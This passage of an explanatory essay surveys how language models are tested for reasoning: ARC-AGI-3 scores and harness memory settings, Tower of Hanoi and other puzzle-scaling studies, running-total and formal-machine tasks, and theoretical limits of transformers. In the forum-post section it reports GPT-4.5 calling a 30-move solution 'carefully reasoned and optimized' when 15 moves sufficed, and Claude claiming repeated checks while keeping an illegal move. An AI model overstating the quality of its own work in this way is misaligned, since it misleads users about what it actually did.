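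Many people did no better. Of the ten who tried ka59, three finished it, two stopped after one level and three never cleared the first. The players who got stuck may have misread the click too, or something else may have stopped them. ka59 is good evidence that success can hide a misunderstanding, but it is much weaker evidence than cd82 of a gap between models and people.

In ar25, a game of mirrored movement, Opus understood the mirroring by step 4 and finished the first level, though its score of 0.15% implies that it took more than four times as many actions as the human baseline. In level 2, the player can also move the mirror's axis. Opus discovered this at step 227 but then invented rules about punching holes and flipping shapes. Nine of the ten people who tried ar25 finished at least five of its eight levels.

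### A wrong theory, or no theory

ARC Prize describes the difference between the two models in terms of compression, or reducing many observations to a short rule. Opus confidently compressed its observations into a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing its observations at all.

In ar25, GPT-5.5 also named the mirror effect, but then went back to trying to classify the game. It considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi without settling on reflection. In ka59, Opus finished the level with a less accurate theory than GPT-5.5, which correctly identified the two outlines and the second character but never committed to a plan.

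The aggregate scores of 0.43% and 0.18% do not show this contrast, but it may be partly an effect of the method. Only GPT-5.5 played in the analysis mode, and a model that has to keep describing its interpretation of the game may well list more possibilities than one that only plays.

### What the harness threw away

OpenAI responded in July 2026, after its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the model's confusion to two features of ARC Prize's harness.

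One was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but it had to work out the game afresh at each turn. A person at the testing centre could remember their thinking from earlier moves.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit holds about 42 frames. By step 50, the model's input no longer included the screen on which it had made a discovery at step 4.

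OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from turn to turn, and instead of dropping old messages, it used compaction, in which the system summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. The post includes a video of Sol attempting one game in both harnesses. With the new settings, Sol finished all six levels, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

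Bigio and Sanders also used ARC Prize's recordings to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI stood to benefit from a low figure, but 48% is plausible because people finished only 42% of the games they tried. By this estimate, Sol scored ten points below the average tester.

OpenAI makes the model, sells the interface and ran the test, and it did not report a separate result for each setting. But the same model played the same games in both conditions, so neither a better model nor familiarity with the public games can easily explain the 25-point gain.

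François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out a harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost. The article leaves open whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface without features that Claude's interface already had. If it did, it is unfair to compare Sol's 7.8% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored the same month.

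### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations. The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cover six settings for how much the model reasons:

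| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning greatly affects performance in the standard harness but hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model with its private reasoning switched off reasons in the visible reply instead, which that harness keeps.

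The bottom row is also relevant to OpenAI's account from July. If Astra produced no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to preserve, and the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from something else, most likely better handling of long conversations. Losing old moves may therefore have hurt performance as much as losing old reasoning. ARC Prize hasn't published a test that changes one setting at a time.

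Astra's notes in the standard harness show how a model can work around a poor memory. In s5i5, a game with extending arms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a sequence of changes to mechanisms, which it identified by colour number. In another game it noted its position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything. Other models had also kept notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense. Each note records only the few facts the next move depends on, rather than all of the grid's four thousand or so cells.

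With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep using many more moves than people even after learning to finish the games. It now describes a pattern closer to all or nothing, in which a model that understands the mechanics plays about as efficiently as a person. Opus's 37 moves in ka59 already looked a little like this, although Opus had misunderstood the game.

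OpenAI and ARC Prize present these results differently. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9%, and its table lists that score next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote explains that Astra ran with two changed settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large rise in about two months.

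ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. The foundation calls Astra a step change but doesn't claim that it has reached general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world mostly lacks. Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, is more wary in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He welcomes the symbolic notes but thinks it isn't known how robust the ability behind them is.

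### Scores up to December

ARC Prize released its next set of results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% there and 100% with a provider adapter. The table lists these figures with the earlier ones. The score for Opus 4.8 comes from Alberto.

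| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | no data |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | no data |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | no data |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | no data |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no data |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no data |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
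| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no data |

"Under 1%" stopped being an accurate description of leading models within a few months. Two models from the spring of 2026 produced the failures in cd82 and ka59.

### How much was memory?

The effects of memory and the model on scores can't be separated, because a better model copes better with a bad memory. The standard harness discarded private reasoning from both Sol and Astra, yet Astra scored eight times as high as Sol. Even with this harness, a model that wrote good enough notes could get well over half the marks, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 came close to that. Most of the gap between 0.43% and 62.7% therefore reflects differences between the models, including their skill at deciding what to write down.

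The harness held models back a lot. Better memory added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games, about two-thirds of its final score, and 36 points to Astra's at maximum effort. Nobody has published a rerun of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 with the changed settings. The nearest evidence is for Opus 4.6, which ARC Prize tested in a harness from Duke University that lets a model search its own history with code. With that harness, its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35.

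ARC Prize takes this contrast as a sign that specially built harnesses work on the games their designers knew and fail on others. But tr87 isn't among the three games ARC Prize lists as known to the designers. The result fits at least as well with the idea that only some of the spring failures were failures of memory. People also found bp35 to be one of the two hardest public games.

Opus saw the container rotate at step 4 and the paint pour by step 6, when both frames were still in view, so the loss of old messages can't explain why it failed to connect them. Nor can it explain Opus's teleport theory in ka59, which Opus formed within 37 moves. Discarded reasoning might have contributed to both failures, if the harness discarded Claude's reasoning as it did Sol's. A model that can read its earlier conclusion but not the doubts that came with it could easily become too sure of it. GPT-5.5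 kept asking what sort of game it was playing, which looks much more like the result of having to start afresh at every turn.

Besides memory and reasoning, perception could also explain the models' scores. People see the game as a picture, while the models in these tests receive it as thousands of characters of text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. ARC Prize had rejected this explanation in the spring because Opus 4.6 could play tr87 from text once it had the Duke harness. One game is weak evidence for rejecting it, and models did much worse on ConceptARC when the form of the input changed. But Astra's near-perfect scores with the Provider Adapter show that reading the game as text is no longer a serious obstacle for the strongest models.

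Two more gaps in the evidence make the rise in scores harder to interpret. Developers could have trained their models on many similar games, as ARC Prize believes happened with its earlier grid puzzles, and outsiders can't tell whether they did. ARC Prize also hasn't repeated its classification of failures for the levels that Astra lost in the standard harness. Those recordings would show whether a much stronger model still wins first levels for the wrong reasons or only runs out of room for its notes.

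## Experiments with longer puzzles: knowing the method and carrying it out

ARC-AGI-3 gives players no rules, so a low score can mean that a model never figured out how a game works. Other experiments state the rules in full and then lengthen the puzzle, which adds steps but doesn't change the method. A model that solves the small versions has probably found the method, so if it fails the large ones, it may have made a mistake while carrying it out.

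The Tower of Hanoi is the best-known puzzle of this kind. It has three pegs and *n* discs of different sizes, which start in a stack on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The method fits in a sentence: move all but the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, then move the rest on top of it. Moving the smaller discs is the same puzzle with one disc fewer, so each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one:

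*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

### Four puzzles of growing size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models. The team worked at Apple and included several of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic. The other puzzles were:

- Checker Jumping: *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides across one empty space. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
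- River Crossing: *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart. They also measured the accuracy of o3-mini and a smaller model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or word fragments). A simulator checked every move, and any illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

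On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored about zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer reasoning traces. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the traces became shorter, even though most of the token budget was still unused. This drop was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a basic limit on how far such models can scale up their reasoning.

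They also examined where solutions appeared in Claude's traces. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on to consider wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found the right solution late, after several wrong ones. On hard puzzles, it never found a right one and often stayed with an early wrong attempt.

### One slip in a thousand moves

A score of zero on a long puzzle doesn't show that a model lacks the method. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly but gets each move right with probability *p*, makes its errors independently, and never corrects them. Its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi is:

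*P* = *p* to the power (2ⁿ − 1)

With 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of success with ten discs is 0.999 to the power of 1,023, or about 36%. The table shows how quickly this chance falls.

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

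In the middle column, the model is exactly as accurate on the last move as on the first. But someone who saw only the overall scores of 97%, 77%, 36% and 2% could easily conclude that its method had stopped working somewhere between eight and twelve discs.

DeepSeek-R1's results come close to this pattern. It solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight discs. If its error rate per move were constant, that would imply 99.3% accuracy per move and a score of about 3% with nine discs. Its actual score with nine discs was about zero, but a true rate of 3% would often produce no successes in 25 attempts.

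Claude's results don't fit a constant error rate as well. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with five discs. If that means 95%, a constant error rate predicts about 66% with eight discs, but Claude scored close to zero. With ten discs, Claude could make more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, while with twelve it failed before the 50th. Chance could explain some of that difference, because the position of the first mistake varies widely even when the error rate is constant. But the drop between five and eight discs suggests that each move became less reliable in the larger puzzles. Claude may have tracked the positions of more discs less accurately, or taken shortcuts when the answer was long.

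Rare slips explain the failures on River Crossing even less well. With three pairs, the puzzle takes only 11 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve it 99% of the time. Claude typically failed by the fourth move. In one trace for two pairs, it considered sending both actors across first and judged this a problem, though both agents would still have been on the other bank. It seems to have had trouble applying the rule about actors and agents. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models may have seen few in training.

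### Output limits and an impossible crossing

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the experiment confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. It objects that models stop short because they have some awareness of their output limits, that the automatic grading did not account for impossible puzzles, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. It recommends accepting answers in other forms, to test whether a model understands a method separately from whether it can carry it out.

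The limit on output is a problem for the largest puzzles. A Hanoi move in the required format takes very roughly ten tokens. The prompt told models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution, and again in the final answer. Writing the list just twice for twelve discs would take about 80,000 tokens, which is over the limit. Eight discs would take only about 5,000, so the limit can't explain why models were already failing there.

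In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer the objection by pointing to when the first mistakes occurred. With eight discs, these typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before a model could run out of room. They still removed the results for more than twelve discs, although by the estimate above, twelve was already too many for a model that followed the prompt exactly.

The objection about impossible puzzles is also correct. Under the River Crossing rule, a boat with three seats can take at most five pairs across, but the original experiment used three seats for six or more pairs. The graders marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. The revised paper drops these sizes. It explains that six or more pairs need a boat with four seats, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but doesn't say that the original versions were unsolvable. The error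 has little effect on the main result, because the models were already failing with three pairs.

A model could instead answer with a short program. The recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi takes a few lines of code, which work for any number of discs. Shojaee and colleagues object that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. This is a fair objection to treating the program as proof of understanding, but it applies equally to the list of moves for a small puzzle, which a model could also have memorised. A puzzle with slightly altered rules would be a better test, whichever form the answer takes.

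Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 with the temperature set to zero, so that it always chose the most likely next token. It still collapsed, at eight discs instead of nine. They conclude that random sampling isn't the main cause. But small errors could still add up, because a model's most likely next token can be wrong.

### Supplying the method

Shojaee and colleagues gave models the method for two of the puzzles by adding pseudocode, a program written in ordinary words, to the prompt. Accuracy barely changed and still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. If the models had been failing because they couldn't find the method, the pseudocode should have helped.

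For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models already had the method but failed to carry it out. Critics suspected the models had memorised such a famous algorithm, in which case supplying it again would add nothing. The team therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and got a similar result.

However, the pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi determines every move, while the one for Checker Jumping has the model try each possible move and back up whenever it gets stuck. A model that follows the Checker Jumping pseudocode still has to search for the solution, which could take many more steps than the solution contains. The Checker Jumping result is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to follow a known sequence of steps.

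Even the Hanoi pseudocode is awkward to follow by hand, because the solver has to remember which of several nested subtasks it is in. A simpler procedure produces the same moves. On odd-numbered moves, the solver shifts the smallest disc one peg in a fixed direction, treating the pegs as a circle. On even-numbered moves, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. A model might carry out this procedure more reliably.

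### A running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures execution alone by using a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word from the list and must add that word's number to a running total. In an invented example, "apple" is 12, "chair" is −30 and "river" is 45. If the words arrive in that order, the correct totals are 12, −18 and 27.

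All but the two smallest models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it answered directly. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Its accuracy fell as the task went on, even though it could do the task at the start.

Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations for the decline. The length of the conversation might itself make the task harder, or a model's earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely. They replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied how many of those were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

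When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, were almost perfect. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest ordinary models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, so that after several wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

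A model that corrected the mistakes by restoring the true total would also have lost marks under this scoring. That is unlikely to explain the result, because ordinary models could add no more than about six numbers at once without writing out steps, and restoring the total at turn 100 would mean adding a hundred numbers.

Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. In their reasoning traces, the models worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers, which may explain the result.

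This result doesn't carry over directly to the Apple puzzles. The Qwen3 models began a new trace at each turn, without their old traces in context, whereas a model solving the Tower of Hanoi writes hundreds of moves in one reply, with all its earlier mistakes still in context. Claude's habit of staying with an early wrong solution would fit self-conditioning within a single trace, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test for that.

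They do respond to Shojaee and colleagues on the main point, arguing that the models must have known the correct plan because they followed it for many moves. The opening moves are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model could copy them from a familiar example. The first 31 moves for eight discs are the same as the complete solution for five, apart from which peg the discs end up on. Starting the model partway through the puzzle would be a better check.

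### Small gains and long tasks

The arithmetic of rare slips also means that small improvements matter a great deal. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is approximately:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a 50% chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A rise from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it allows a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

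Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could complete in one reply while giving the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 completed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would require about 99.99% accuracy per addition.

This result shows that models released only months apart in 2025 differed greatly in how long they could carry out a known method. It doesn't mean GPT-5 would solve a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi 90% of the time, because the numbers in a sum can be added in any order or in separate groups, while the moves in the puzzle have to follow one another and the solver has to keep track of every disc. The collapse at seven or eight discs was seen in models from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about those of late 2026.

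Neither team gave the same tasks to people. Sinha and colleagues say that people usually improve at a task with practice. But someone who had to write out 1,023 Hanoi moves without any discs would probably make mistakes too, and those mistakes would hardly show that the person didn't understand the puzzle.

### Simulating simple machines

In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (April 2026), Dong, Xiao and colleagues tested execution on a wider range of formal rules. They built 115 tasks around a classification that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, which sorts systems of rules by the kind of memory a machine needs to apply them.

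One example is the rule that a string must consist of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. The string "aaabbb" obeys it and "aaabb" doesn't. A machine with a small fixed memory can't apply this rule to strings of every length, because a long enough run of *a*'s exceeds the highest count it can store. A machine with a stack can, by adding an item for each *a* and removing one for each *b*. If an equal number of *c*'s has to follow, one stack is no longer enough.

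In a typical task, the model receives the complete instructions for a machine and has to simulate it on a short string such as "abba". It then reports the number of steps, the machine's final state and how many marks of each of two kinds the machine made. The answer counts as correct only if all four parts are right. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the 12 models.

| Type of rule | Memory the machine needs | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
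|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.8% |
| Context-free, one possible next step | A stack | 20.7% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Context-free, several possible next steps | A stack | 28.6% | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Context-sensitive | A tape limited by the input's length | 25.0% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Recursively enumerable | An unlimited tape | 21.7% | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that performance falls strictly as the rules become more demanding, but the trend in their figures is less consistent. DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the simplest rules, and o3 did better on context-sensitive rules than on the easier kind of context-free ones. The percentages also don't match the stated numbers of tasks, since no model can score 28.6% on 15 questions with one attempt at each. Small differences between levels are therefore unreliable, but scores were clearly low overall.

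The study also concludes that the models understand formal rules but fail to execute them. To test this, the team had DeepSeek V3.1 rate wrong answers from seven models on a scale of 1 to 5. Scores ranged from 3.65 to 4.38 for interpreting terms such as "state" and "transition", and from 2.96 to 3.98 for applying the machine's rules.

This is weak support for the conclusion. DeepSeek V3.1 was rating its own answers along with those of other models. More importantly, the team selected answers that were wrong, and a wrong answer usually contains a step that misapplies the rules, so a lower rating for applying them is almost guaranteed. A direct test would have a model explain what a machine does and then simulate it, and would compare the two scores. The *PotARCin* experiment did something similar with grid puzzles and found mostly general unreliability.

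Repeated attempts give better evidence that the models had some grasp of the tasks. DeepSeek V3.1 was right 12.5% of the time on average, but at least one of its 32 attempts was correct on 39.1% of the tasks. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain most of that when an answer has several parts. But the model had no reliable way to pick out the right attempt, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy only to 17.4%. Conventional programs solved the same tasks perfectly in under a thousandth of a second.

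### The tile that moved through another

People would probably forgive a model for losing count after several hundred steps, but a mistake that breaks the rules of a small puzzle and remains after repeated checks is harder to excuse. The forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes such a mistake by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode.

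The puzzle was a 3 × 3 grid with six named tiles and three empty squares. Tiles could move only into an empty square directly beside, above or below them, and the task was to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. According to its trace, Claude checked its solution several times. But in move 7, it moved the Snake tile to the left, where the Flower tile was in the way. It also described Snake as moving to position 6, where Snake already was. Snake was missing from Claude's next diagram.

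The user asked about move 7. Claude noticed the mistake about position 6 and rewrote the move, but Snake still slid left into Flower's square. The trace again indicated that Claude had reconsidered the whole solution more than once. Claude acknowledged the illegal move only after the user pointed it out.

DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a tile diagonally at least once, and they too acknowledged the error when told. GPT-4.5 called its 30-move solution "carefully reasoned and optimized", but an online solver found a solution with 15 moves.

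Claude did much better when the user began with a general question about how to find the shortest solution to such a puzzle. It named a suitable algorithm, and when it received the grid, it wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution. As with the car wash, the model had relevant knowledge that it didn't use when it went straight to the problem. But running a program also meant that Claude didn't have to keep track of the tiles itself, so better planning wasn't the only reason it succeeded.

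These are one person's informal tests on models from early 2025, with no count of how often the errors occurred. The post argues that later success on the same puzzles would prove nothing, because developers could train models on them. That is reasonable for those exact puzzles, but if the failures are evidence of poor generalisation, success on new puzzles of the same kind must count as evidence against it.

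### What models and people write while they work

Claude's trace contained plenty of checking, at least in words. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) examines how common this is, using 192,212 traces from models working with text, sound and images, and 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud.

The team drew on psychology research to list 28 elements of reasoning. Abstraction, for instance, means generalising from specific cases. Verification means checking a step or conclusion against set criteria, while evaluation means judging whether the whole approach is working. Self-awareness covers remarks about what the solver knows or can do. GPT-4.1 marked the passages where each element appeared and scored each element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2).

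People and 15 models worked on the same 30 problems, none of which required expert knowledge. The table gives the average scores for four of the elements, adjusted for length because longer traces tend to contain more of every element.

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
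| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Overall, models abstracted and checked their work more often than people did, although a simple account of the models' failures would predict the opposite. Of the 28 elements, only self-awareness and awareness of the situation appeared more often in people's traces than in models'.

The models' traces contained far less checking when their answers were wrong than when they were right, and this gap was smaller for people. Abstraction was slightly more common in the models' wrong answers than in their right ones, so generalising more often didn't make a model more likely to succeed.

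People's average score for logical coherence also fell from 1.81 in correct traces to 1.02 in incorrect ones, while the models' incorrect traces remained highly coherent. Readers might therefore spot a person's bad reasoning more easily than a model's, although the team didn't test this.

Several features of the comparison favour the models. People often skip familiar steps when they think aloud, whereas a reasoning model's training encourages it to write them down. The averages imply that about 80% of the models' answers were graded correct, compared with fewer than 40% of people's. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Where a problem had no checkable answer, it compared each response with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so people who reached a different but sensible conclusion may have been marked down.

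Counting the elements in a trace also can't show whether they helped. A trace that mentions a check may count as containing verification even if the check misses an illegal move. Traces also may not reflect how models reach their answers, a common concern that *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) raises too.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues found that models usually started building a solution before they had described the problem. Successful traces, from both people and models, tended to begin by identifying what mattered in the problem. The team then told models to follow the order of steps found in successful traces. For a dilemma, this meant identifying the values in conflict, listing possible ways to resolve it, and working out where each would lead. The strongest models improved by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems and by 18.8 on dilemmas. Weaker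 models became less accurate, so the instructions helped only models that could already carry out the steps.

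## Explanations from theory and from the inside of models

The strongest models did better when they were told to work out what matters before solving a problem, so they had abilities that the question alone didn't bring out. This doesn't explain why the question alone wasn't enough. Researchers have looked for causes in how models learn, what data they are trained on and how much they can compute at once. A proposed cause is useful if it predicts which mistakes a model will and won't make, because researchers can then test it.

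### When the usual answer is wrong

In the first phase of training, a model scores better the more probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Texts that mention a 50-metre trip and a choice between walking and driving presumably favour walking, so a model trained on them tends to answer "walk". The unusual purpose of the trip has to outweigh this tendency for the model to answer "drive".

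This account predicts that a model's wrong answers will usually be common ones. It also predicts that a model will do worse when the right answer is unlikely text, even if a fixed rule determines that answer. For example, writing a sentence backwards takes the same steps whether the result is a well-known proverb or a jumble of words. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) cites experiments by McCoy and colleagues that support the second prediction. In those experiments, models had more trouble when the answer, the input or the task was improbable.

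The car wash question fits the first prediction, since the models that recommended walking gave much the same reasons. The purpose of the trip did shift Li and colleagues' seven models towards driving, but not enough to outweigh the common pattern.

Peng and colleagues describe another way that probabilities can cause errors. When no continuation is clearly the most likely, the model still has to pick one, and a bad pick can spoil everything after it. Errors of this kind should vary from run to run. In Wunderlich's trial, however, 33 of 53 models never chose to drive in ten runs, which looks more like a strong preference than a close choice between options.

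Song and colleagues report that researchers also attribute reasoning errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, because it can be spread too thinly on complex tasks. Other researchers point out that LLMs learn from text without acting in the world. The car wash mistake doesn't support one of these explanations over another, because each would lead a model to overlook the car.

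### A grandfather in one step

Most current LLMs are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position in the text collect information from earlier positions as a weighted average. Harder questions don't get more layers, so a model can do only a limited amount of computing before it produces the next token.

Peng and colleagues studied what this means for function composition, which is applying one rule to the result of another. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of everyone in a large family, then everyone's father, and then asks for the father of Ann's mother. Ann's mother is Beth and Beth's father is Carl. If *g* gives a person's mother and *f* gives a person's father, the answer is *f*(*g*(Ann)) = Carl.

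In a model with only one layer, the position that has to produce the answer starts with Ann's name and collects information from both lists at once, before it has received Beth's name. It therefore can't select the entry for Beth's father and has to take in a summary of the whole list of fathers.

The proof turns this into a puzzle about messages. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of fathers, and Xavier has to answer. Grace can tell Xavier that Ann's mother is Beth. Faye can't hear Grace and doesn't know which entry matters, so she has to describe her entire list. With *n* people there are *n*ⁿ possible lists, so telling them apart takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier will sometimes be wrong.

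A transformer layer has *H* attention heads. From Faye's part of the text, each head collects *d* numbers and one total weight, all at a precision of *p* bits. The layer can't answer every question correctly if:

*n* log₂ *n* > *H*(*d* + 1)*p*

Its error rate, averaged over all possible lists and questions, is then at least:

(*n* log₂ *n* − *H*(*d* + 1)*p*) / (3*n* log₂ *n*)

A hypothetical layer with 8 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16-bit precision can collect 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits. A list of fathers for 500 people needs about 4,500 bits, so the theorem doesn't apply. A list for 2,000 people needs about 21,900 bits, so the layer must get at least about 21% of the questions wrong. The guaranteed minimum error rate stays below one third, however large the family grows.

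The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The model has a single layer, whereas language models in everyday use have dozens.
- The lists are random. Real families have patterns, such as siblings with the same father, which make a list easier to summarise.
- The answer has to appear immediately, with no written steps before it.

The difficulty is having to collect information before knowing what to look for, and composition itself matters less than it seems. Peng and colleagues note that the same argument applies to a long list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token.

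### More layers, or more writing

A second layer could solve the family problem by finding Beth in the first layer and Carl in the second. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved more generally that for any fixed number of layers *L*, there is a task made of *L* chained functions that a small transformer with *L* layers can't solve on long enough prompts, while a small one with *L* + 1 layers can. The proof relies on each position collecting information only from earlier text, so the order of the lists matters.

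"Long enough" is doing a lot of work here. The theorem covers models for which:

*Hdp* ≤ *n* to the power 2^(−4*L*)

In this formula, *n* is the length of the prompt in tokens. With two layers, the exponent is 1/256. For the hypothetical layer size above, *Hdp* is 8,192, and the theorem applies only when *n* is a number with about a thousand digits. A tighter proof might cover shorter prompts, but this one sets no practical limit on any model.

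A different architecture would not necessarily avoid the problem either. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) derives a similar limit for a single layer of a state-space model, a design that processes text while updating a fixed-size memory.

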